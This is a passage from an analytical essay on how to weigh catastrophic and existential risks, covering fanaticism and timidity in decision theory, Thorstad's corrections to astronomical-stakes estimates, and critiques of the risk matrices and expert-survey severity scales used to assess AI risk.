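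One argument is that any civilisation good enough to survive will eventually reach something near the best. The reply is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Richer people may run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on moral aims, but those aims could be mistaken, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

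Another argument is that value has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations come close to it. But value probably has no matching lower limit, so this would produce a long tail of terrible futures instead of two clusters. The last argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future devoted to anything else is worth very little. MacAskill and Assadi answer that different groups may divide the resources, and if half go to the best use, the future has about half the greatest possible value.

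Critics reply that this is an objection to a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. In MacAskill and Assadi's version of maxipok, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, and he acknowledged that the idea of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied continuously. The critics argue that opponents of a rule of thumb need to offer a better one that people could follow. Rival governments may find it much easier to agree to avoid extinction than to agree on which values to make permanent. Some critics also defend a weaker split between futures, arguing that most arrangements that permanently rule out the best futures may leave less than a tenth of the possible value and would therefore count as existential catastrophes.

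This is a reasonable defence of maxipok as a default. It doesn't cover the world government, which lowers the future's value by only 5%. Anyone using the rule therefore still has to check whether an action changes K by a larger proportion than it changes P. Finite stakes make this check possible. The world government is worth having if it makes the future less than 1% worse, whereas a lexical rule with extinction in the top tier would require it however much worse it made the future.

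### How many future lives are at stake

Thorstad argues that the usual estimates of the stakes are far too high, even for people who maximise expected total welfare. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹⁶ future lives is worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad points out that this must refer to the risk over the entire billion years in which those lives would be lived. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity needs a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. This seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires making every century about 100,000 times safer, which people alive today cannot do.

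Estimates like Bostrom's also leave out *background risk*, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. And they assume that the population stays large, whereas many demographers expect it to shrink. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born. Adding these corrections to option B has a dramatic effect:

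| Assumption | Expected future lives | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's scenario, no background risk | 10¹⁶ | 1 million times as bad |
| The same, with a 0.1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 100 times as bad |
| The same, with a 1% risk per century | 100 billion | 11 times as bad |
| Low fertility, no background risk | 30 billion | 3.8 times as bad |
| Bostrom's scenario, with a 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 1.2 times as bad |

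B remains worse in every row, but in the lower rows its priority is no longer close to absolute.

The estimated cost of saving a year of life through precautions changes just as much. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that, on one of their models, a $250 billion programme to cut biological risks by 1% would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total extinction risk is 20% per century, and that it is between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

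The stakes become very large again if the danger is temporary. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis and regards it as the best defence of astronomical stakes, though he doubts that it is true. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, the world is worth about 6,400 centuries of human life, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%.

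People who doubt such hopeful scenarios still have to include them when calculating an expected value. Suppose someone gives Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise expects 4 billion. The average is still about 10 trillion, which makes B 1,000 times as bad as A. Thorstad's corrections therefore greatly reduce the priority of preventing extinction for people who are confident in them, but reduce it much less for people who are not.

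### Whether smaller catastrophes also have permanent effects

All these comparisons assume that humanity recovers from A. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question this kind of assumption. For each disaster, they divide the share of all present and future lives that would be lost by the share of present lives that would be lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If governments already spend so that another dollar would bring the same short-term benefit whichever risk it went to, a donor who cares about the future should fund work on the risks with the highest ratios.

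The ratio for a smaller disaster depends on how many children the survivors have:

- If social norms determine family size, a population that falls by half stays at half its former path. The ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.
- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they have larger families until the population recovers. If the future is long, the ratio is close to 0.
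- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, survivors earn higher wages and give up more income when they spend time raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people causes an even larger percentage fall in the long run. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35%.

Wars also destroy factories and cities. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. In standard models, wages and family sizes then stay the same, and the population remains half as large forever.

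If A's effects are permanent, the size of the future does not affect how A compares with B. A would kill 1 in 8,000 people. If every later generation is also smaller by 1 in 8,000, the expected loss of future lives is 0.01 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 8,000 = 12.5 billion from A and 10 billion from B. A is slightly worse, by the same ratio as in the simple product, whether the future would hold 10¹⁶ lives or 10³⁶. B is worse only if humanity eventually makes up more than a fifth of A's loss.

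The permanent effect requires present fertility patterns to last as long as humanity does, which seems unlikely over a billion years. Alexandrie and Eden themselves question whether the Barro-Becker fertility model would hold indefinitely. They calculate that $100 spent on a mixture of malaria nets and investment would add 275 billion future lives, about 1,000 times as many as a published estimate for biosecurity, but they warn against taking such figures literally. Their work is more convincing as a challenge to the idea that only extinction can have permanent effects.

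### Recklessness, timidity or circular preferences

Even if the stakes are as large as Bostrom thinks, it is uncomfortable to let a 1 in 10³² chance decide anything. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard this is to avoid. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1%:

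| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. In general, a theory must have at least one of three properties:

- *Recklessness.* For any sure gain and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some finite gain so large that the tiny chance of it is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
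- *Timidity.* Some slight fall in the probability of a gain is so important that no increase in its size can make up for it.
- *Non-transitivity.* The last ticket is not better than the first, although each one is better than the one before.

The proof resembles the sequence argument about pain, with probability in place of intensity. It starts with any sure gain. If the theory isn't timid, some larger gain with a slightly lower probability is better. Repeating this step brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure gain, so the theory is reckless. Unlike degrees of pain, probabilities have a precise scale with no natural break.

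The argument also works for harms. A 99.9% chance of losing 10 million people seems worse than the certain loss of 1 million, and a 99.8% chance of losing 100 million seems worse still. After about 13,800 such steps, the argument concludes that a one-in-a-million chance of a vastly larger loss is worse than the certain loss of 1 million. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that, at some step, a loss ten times as large is no worse if it is 0.1% less likely.

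Expected value is reckless if every life adds the same amount. Buchak's risk-weighted theory is also reckless, even for cautious people, unless utility has an upper limit. It values a chance p of a gain y at r(p) × u(y), so as long as r(p) is above zero, a large enough u(y) makes the product as large as we like.

### The costs of recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory recreates the *St Petersburg game*. In the usual version, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, so the gamble is better than every one of its own outcomes, which is strange. Whatever the player wins, they would rather swap it for another game.

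A reckless person must also give absolute priority to infinite gains. Suppose they prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite future to saving everyone alive today. An infinite future would be better still, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite future to saving everyone alive today. This reasoning works for any probability, as long as infinite futures are possible.

Replacing a lexical rule or an infinite penalty with a very large finite penalty therefore doesn't solve the problem of tiny probabilities. With finite stakes, the size of the probability matters again, so we can dismiss B if its probability is low enough. But if we add up lives without a limit, a large enough future makes even that probability too high to dismiss, and any chance of an infinite future outweighs any finite stakes.

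Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may change fewer decisions than one would expect, because a flourishing civilisation would be in the best position to create finite value and to find any source of infinite value. The reasons for those decisions would still be odd. For example, the main objection to smoking might be that it lowers your chance of living until somebody discovers how to make life infinitely good, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. They also imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible but who, if they were reckless, would probably spend almost everything on looking for it instead of building a utopia.

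### The costs of timidity

Timid theories have to reject trades that seem obviously good. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that in 99 of every 100 cases in which it works, it saves 10,000 people, and in the other case it saves 999. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A theory on which this is no better than the original machine must reject one of the changes, although each multiplies the likely benefit by ten and saves only one fewer person in an unlikely case.

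Timidity also makes present choices depend on remote events. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives to bring the universe close to it, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be almost worthless. Timidity can also recommend the kind of long shot it was designed to avoid. In a utopia whose history is probably just as happy, people might have to give up a benefit for everyone alive in order to help a few, in case a conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true. Extra welfare would matter much only if the theory were true, because total value would otherwise already be near the limit.

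For harms, timidity requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a limit on how good things can get, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks that accepting fanaticism is better than accepting what follows from rejecting it. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can save one person from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Most people would save the person, but Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1 million.

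His most elaborate argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little:

1. Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that a tiny chance of a vast benefit is no better than a certain modest one.
2. The total value of the world also includes whatever happened in the Indus Valley. Suppose our uncertainty about this has fat enough tails in both directions.
3. Once we add that uncertain value to both options, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure benefit to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. It is then better by *stochastic dominance*, a principle that almost every decision theory accepts.
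4. If historians discovered exactly what happened there, this person would again say that the gamble is no better, whatever the discovery was.

So they must prefer the gamble now, even though they know that learning the truth would change their mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose they compare two separate St Petersburg games, the second with slightly higher prizes. They prefer the second game. But whatever prize they learn it pays, that prize is finite, so they would then rather have the first game. The principle behind Wilkinson's argument therefore rules out fanaticism too.

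Russell finds a similar weakness in the argument about distant galaxies, which relies on the principle that lives we can't affect shouldn't influence our choices. Suppose lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y each create 1, 3, 7 and so on happy lives with the same probabilities, so W is clearly better than either. If distant lives are irrelevant, W here and a second W in another galaxy, which always has the same outcome, must be better than X here and Y there. But we can link the lotteries so that a coin toss decides which of X and Y creates a single life, while the other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. X and Y together then create exactly as many lives as the two Ws in every case, so the two Ws can't be better.

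Narrower versions of both principles can still support fanaticism, and Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. But his result shows that some of the simplest general principles count against it, which undermines one attraction of the view, that it seemed to follow from such principles.

### Limits on utility and on small probabilities

Those principles fit better with a utility function that has an upper and a lower limit. MacAskill and Assadi also find an upper limit intuitive in one respect. They describe a society of 100 billion free and happy people. Common sense suggests that giving up this society for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would not be worth it, however good that future would be.

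But a limit on total value doesn't necessarily reduce the priority of preventing extinction. Suppose a world with n present and future lives has a utility of n ÷ (n + 10¹³), which rises towards 1. A future of 10¹⁶ lives has a utility of 0.999. This is so close to the limit that losing a million people barely lowers utility, and A's expected loss is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Extinction would still remove almost all of the 0.999. B's chance of extinction must now fall below about 1 in a quadrillion before A is worse, compared with 1 in a trillion without the limit. The limit stops people from gambling a good future on a slightly better one, but makes them even more willing to sacrifice present lives to protect it.

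We could avoid this by limiting the value of the future separately. Russell describes a similar model that adds nearby value and distant value, each with its own limit. If all future generations can count for at most 10 trillion present lives, A is worse whenever B's chance is below about 1 in a billion, however many people the future might contain. But then no improvement in the future could make up for a large enough loss today. The choice of limit also largely determines how much priority preventing extinction receives.

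Uncertainty about ethics makes any limit harder to keep, because someone who averages over moral theories must include those without a limit, as Baker argued. Beckstead and Thomas show that such a person must be reckless even without a common scale for comparing the theories, if they maximise expected utility and always prefer an option that is better on some theories and worse on none. Someone can avoid this conclusion by following only the theory they find most likely.

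Another proposal for preventing recklessness is to ignore small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas improve on the usual de minimis threshold with a rule they call *tail discounting*. It arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of probability at each end, except to break ties. If that share is 1 in 100,000, the rule ignores B's chance of extinction and ranks A as worse. Dividing an outcome into several less likely ones doesn't change the ranking, because they all stay at the same end of the order. But a trivial difference in probability is still decisive near the cut-off, as in the collider example. A gamble whose chance of success is just above the cut-off can also still beat any sure gain, so the rule permits most of the recklessness it was meant to prevent.

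Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, relies on stochastic dominance alone, hoping to justify maximising expected value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Without background uncertainty, neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to kill somebody and B is more likely to kill everyone. The theory therefore permits either choice. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, since the theory doesn't rank refusing a fanatical gamble above accepting it.

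Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool that people can do without when values are huge, as they did for most of history. That is a sensible response to the devil's 50,000th offer. It is less useful for B, where the stakes are huge but safety engineers routinely deal with probabilities of that size, and someone still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the probability.

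## Severity scales and risk tables for AI

Laws rarely require anyone to multiply probability by severity. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. International safety standards use similar wording, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the level of risk in these standards as "some combination" of the two. Multiplication is one way to combine them, but lexical rules and lookup tables are others. The Act's definition is therefore compatible with almost every rule discussed so far, and whoever designs the assessment method chooses among them. For AI, that is mostly the people who write severity scales and risk tables.

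### How a risk table works

A risk table, or risk matrix, has bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The analyst picks one band from each side, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" and "between 100 and 1,000 deaths", and reads a risk level from the cell where they meet.

Suppose each band starts at ten times the value of the one below it, and a hazard's risk level is its likelihood band's number plus its severity band's number. Adding the band numbers is then roughly equivalent to multiplying probability by severity. If a hazard becomes ten times as likely but kills a tenth as many people, its level stays the same. The method is coarse, because two hazards in the same cell can differ by a factor of nearly 100 in expected deaths, but it doesn't systematically overweight large or small accidents.

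If the designer makes each severity band start at 100 times the value of the one below and changes nothing else, a hundredfold increase in deaths raises the level by one, as a tenfold increase in probability does. The table then scores deaths as if they were raised to the power 0.5, which is strong catastrophe acceptance. With tenfold severity bands and hundredfold likelihood bands, the exponent is 2, as steep as the old Dutch limit line. The three tables have the same rows, columns and cell numbers, so a reader can't tell them apart without reading the band definitions.

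Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he calls range compression, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. He calls them "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises, because they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

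A table with only four cells is enough to show how this happens. The dividing lines are a 50% chance and 50 deaths. A hazard above both lines is high risk, one above a single line is medium, and one below both is low:

- 60% chance of 15 deaths: 9 expected deaths, medium
- 40% chance of 35 deaths: 14 expected deaths, low
- 15% chance of 60 deaths: 9 expected deaths, medium

The hazard with the most expected deaths gets the lowest rating. Using this table to decide whether to tackle the second hazard before either of the others would always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Large catastrophes are nearly always rarer than small accidents, so we should expect this pattern in tables that cover both.

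Cox also objects that nobody can objectively assign a severity band to a hazard whose consequences are uncertain. If a chemical leak might kill five people or 5,000 depending on the wind, two competent analysts can put it in different bands and reach opposite conclusions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 faults of this kind and recommends replacing the tables with fully quantitative methods.

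### A risk table for AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed table of this kind for AI. The paper adapts a method that engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. The assessor considers how an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world could each lead to harm, then breaks each scenario into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each event given those before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the scenario. If a dangerous capability has a 1 in 10 chance of existing, a 1 in 100 chance of misuse if it exists, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster if someone misuses it, the scenario has a probability of one in a million. The assessor then picks a likelihood band and a severity band and, rather than multiplying them, uses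 a table to convert the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. These figures come from Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Starting at 21, the running products are:

- 21
- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

These numbers, rounded, are the starting points of bands two to six. The scale stops there because the next product would be about 117 billion, far more than the number of people alive. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a series that grows at an increasing rate because harm from AI might cascade from a local incident to a global one. Each severity band therefore spans a larger factor than the one before, from 20 at the bottom to more than 140 between the last two starting points. Every likelihood band except the lowest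 spans a factor of ten.

Multiplying the minimum of each likelihood band by the minimum of each severity band is a simple test of the levels:

| Risk level | Fewest expected deaths | Most expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 350,000 (1 in 10 chance of 3.5 million) | 50 million (1 in 10 chance of 500 million) |
| 8 | 4,000 (1 in 10 chance of 40,000) | 500,000 (1 in 1,000 chance of 500 million) |
| 7 | 70 (1 in 10 chance of 700) | 5,000 (1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million) |
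| 6 | 5 (1 in 100 million chance of 500 million) | 350 (1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million) |

Each level covers a wide range of expected deaths, and the ranges overlap. A case with 350,000 expected deaths can therefore get a higher level (9) than one with 500,000 (8). The discrepancy is much larger when a case is well above the minimum of its band. A 1 in 200 chance of human extinction means 40 million expected deaths but gets level 8, while a 1 in 10 chance of losing 3.5 million people means 350,000 expected deaths and gets level 9.

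The mismatch between the two sets of bands causes this. Level 8 includes a 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths, a 1 in 100 chance of 3.5 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 million. From the first to the last, the death toll rises by a factor of 12,500 while the probability falls by a factor of 100, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.49 on the death toll. That is further from proportional counting than the 0.84 Rheinberger found when he asked people about road accidents.

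At low probabilities, the table instead gives catastrophes more weight than their expected deaths would. In the top severity band, the level falls by only one for each hundredfold drop in likelihood. A 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths is therefore at level 6, the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million, although it has only a seventieth of the expected deaths. Someone could defend giving catastrophes either more or less weight than their expected deaths would, but it is hard to think of a reason to give them less when they are fairly likely and more when they are remote. This pattern is most likely unintended.

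### Options A and B in the table

Option A, with its 1 in 100 chance of killing 1 million people, falls in the fourth severity band and gets level 7. Option B, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion, falls in the sixth band and also gets level 7. The tie is reasonable, since A has 10,000 expected deaths and B has 8,000, but it is largely luck. B would stay at level 7 even if its probability rose to just under 1 in 10,000, which would mean nearly 800,000 expected deaths. If A's probability fell slightly below 1 in 100, A would drop to level 6 and B would rank as worse.

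The top severity band includes both human extinction and a disaster that kills 500 million people and leaves more than 7 billion survivors. Counting only deaths, extinction is 16 times as bad, and on Parfit's view the gap is far larger. A precaution that ensured that most of humanity survived a disaster, without making the disaster less likely, would not change the risk level.

The same band shows a problem with measuring catastrophes in money. In most of the bands, $10 million of damage counts as much as one death. At that rate, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion of damage, many times the value of everything people own. The top band instead starts at $400 trillion, or $800,000 per death, so it gives each life less weight relative to money than most of the lower bands do.

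The likelihood scale also has a gap near the bottom. The second-lowest band ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest begins at 1 in a trillion, so probabilities in between have no band. If B's chance of causing extinction were one in a billion, it would fall in this gap despite causing 8 expected deaths. The lowest band scores 0 at every severity, which makes it a de minimis threshold. If assessors round down in the gap, extinction drops from level 6 to level 0 just below 1 in 100 million, where it still causes 80 expected deaths. If they round up, the drop happens at one in a trillion, where expected deaths are close to zero. Rounding up is clearly better, but adding a row for each missing factor of ten would make rounding unnecessary.

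Wisakanto and colleagues also depart from the sum of products on purpose in another way. When several scenarios affect the same part of a system, its rating is the highest level among them, so that averaging cannot dilute the worst one. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method uses the highest estimate. Both choices are cautious about each scenario but ignore how many there are. Ten separate scenarios that each carry a 1 in 100 chance of 3.5 million deaths cause 350,000 expected deaths in total, as many as the smallest case in level 9, but the system's rating is still 8. The final report also counts the scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice this, but not from the headline number alone.

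The strongest argument for such a table is that nobody knows the probability of many AI risks to within a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands avoid false precision, and that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This justifies using bands, but not discarding the product of probability and severity. An assessor who has picked a band for each could multiply their endpoints and report the resulting range of expected deaths beside the risk level. The project's website, PRA for AI, offers the method as a spreadsheet, which could calculate this range automatically.

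### Averaging severity levels in an expert survey

Another way to combine likelihood and severity is to number the severity levels and average them, weighting each by its likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 risks from AI, experts in that area divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers.

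MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results by one of the groups behind the survey, explains the average with an invented risk that scores 2.55. MIT FutureTech also publishes the definitions of the levels. In terms of deaths, the first two levels involve none, the third 1 to 99, the fourth up to 1 million, and the fifth more than 1 million or a threat to humanity's existence. The table below recalculates the example using the fewest deaths at each level:

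| Severity level | Chance | Contribution to the average | Fewest deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Minor | 30% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Substantial | 30% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4. Severe | 15% | 0.60 | 100 | 15 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 5% | 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 100% | 2.55 | | 50,015 |

The chance of catastrophe accounts for about a tenth of the average but more than 99.9% of the expected deaths. If a safety measure turned every catastrophe into a merely severe event, the average would fall from 2.55 to 2.50, while expected deaths would fall from about 50,000 to 20.

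The figures depend on where in each band the harm falls. If severe events typically killed 500,000 people, they would add 75,000 expected deaths, more than the catastrophes do in the table. If the catastrophes were extinctions, they would add 400 million. All these cases have the same average of 2.55.

Numbering the severity levels 1 to 5 makes each step count the same, so moving from severe to catastrophic adds no more than moving from a bruise to a broken leg. A risk that is certain to injure people without killing anyone has an average severity of 2. So does a risk with a 25% chance of killing more than a million people and a 75% chance of doing nothing. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* calls this kind of calculation semi-quantitative arithmetic. The levels form an ordinal scale, so their numbers give only the order, but averaging treats them as amounts.

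Option A's million deaths are at level 4 and option B's extinction is at level 5, so A's average level is 1.03 and B's is 1.000004. Measured from 1, the lowest possible average, A is 7,500 times as bad as B. The scale makes extinction only a third worse than the loss of a million people, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.03.

This compression comes from the numbering. Saeri and colleagues refer to a standard that recommends ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact, so they seem to have been aiming for that measure. They also report the chance of catastrophe separately, which corrects much of the problem. Dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, have almost the same average as false information (3.49 and 3.44), but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and false information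 12.8%. Because the experts supplied full distributions, readers can also apply their own weights.

The survey counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, along with the global collapse of democracy and the global loss of privacy, and experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values a life at $100,000, one-eightieth of the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was using. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage, so it would be a catastrophe in the survey, but Wisakanto and colleagues use it as an example of the third of their six levels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

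This affects the survey's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new measures. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that most established frameworks would call such a probability intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths, but less obvious for a loss of $100 billion, which storms and earthquakes have caused several times since 2005. The result is good evidence that experts are worried, but it doesn't show that each of the 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of causing mass death.

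### Limits for the worst harms

Some industries avoid averages and scores by setting a probability limit for a particular kind of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Both rules work like the cap on risk discussed earlier.

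AI companies mostly base their risk thresholds on what a model can do. A company might decide to add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that crossing such a threshold shows that harm is possible but not how probable it is. A model would cross it at the same point whether it was available to 100 vetted scientists or to a billion people. Companies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk because they can test a model more easily than they can predict what criminals will do with it, and they don't claim that likelihood is unimportant.

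Another practice is to measure only *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. This is harmless if the baseline stays fixed, but some developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, eight releases can all pass and still more than double the risk.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose returning to probability and severity. They summarise a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities on how to sort AI systems into tiers of expected harm, each with safety measures decided in advance. A developer that couldn't get a system into an acceptable tier would not be allowed to deploy it. They leave the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them to public deliberation, since these depend on how much risk a society will accept.

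In one illustration, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. If the dividing line followed expected harm exactly, a serious harm would have to be between 17 and 95 times as bad as an insignificant one. That is a small difference if "serious" means that people die. The figures are only meant to show what such a table looks like, but a regulator who chooses plausible percentages can easily commit to a ratio between harms that nobody has considered.

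One part of the proposal deliberately departs from probability times severity. Each tier would have a safety buffer, so that a system close to a cut-off goes into the higher tier, and higher tiers would have larger buffers. If the limit for some disaster were 1 in 10,000, a tenfold buffer would require a developer to show that the probability is below 1 in 100,000. A larger buffer for the worst disasters is consistent with expected value if it only corrects for less reliable estimates. But Caputo and colleagues also want more caution because the harm itself is more severe. A buffer that grows for this reason is a form of catastrophe aversion, with the advantage that everyone can see how large it is.

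Some harms, such as losing control of an AI system or damage to people's rights, may be too hard to quantify. For these, one proposal is to describe a few representative scenarios. Each complete scenario would define a top tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. This makes the tiers usable without a number for severity, but it doesn't show how to compare the top tier of one scenario with the top tier of another.

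### Existential outcomes as separate endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, question whether the worst outcomes belong on one scale at all. They treat existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints:

- *Extinction.* No living humans remain.
- *Irreversible collapse.* People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
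- *Permanent disempowerment.* People may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

One approach describes the state of the world by three separate quantities, for survival, civilisation and human influence, which need not share a scale. A count of deaths can't replace them, because a disaster might kill most of humanity and leave survivors who recover, while disempowerment might be permanent without killing anyone. The immediate damage isn't enough to judge severity either, since two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one destroys the knowledge needed to rebuild.

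The probabilities of the three endpoints can still be combined, but the total depends on how much they overlap. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 1%, if they always occur together, to 3%, if they never do. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that don't. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, which would then have a 5% chance of leading to at least one endpoint. The risk from this route is 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually hand over control without a catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, and a severity scale based on deaths would miss two-thirds of it.

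This approach intentionally departs from probability times severity by not assigning a single severity that could be multiplied. It is well suited to its purpose of explaining how a disaster might become permanent, but much less helpful for choosing between policies. A policy that is better on all three counts is better overall, but if it is better on one and worse on another, the approach gives no ranking. Anyone who leaves the policies unranked has given up completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

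The world government in the earlier example would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% but add a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. Under the three-part description, we can't compare creating that government with not creating it unless we also judge how bad tyranny is. The table by Wisakanto and colleagues doesn't require that judgment, but only because it assigns level 9 to both choices.
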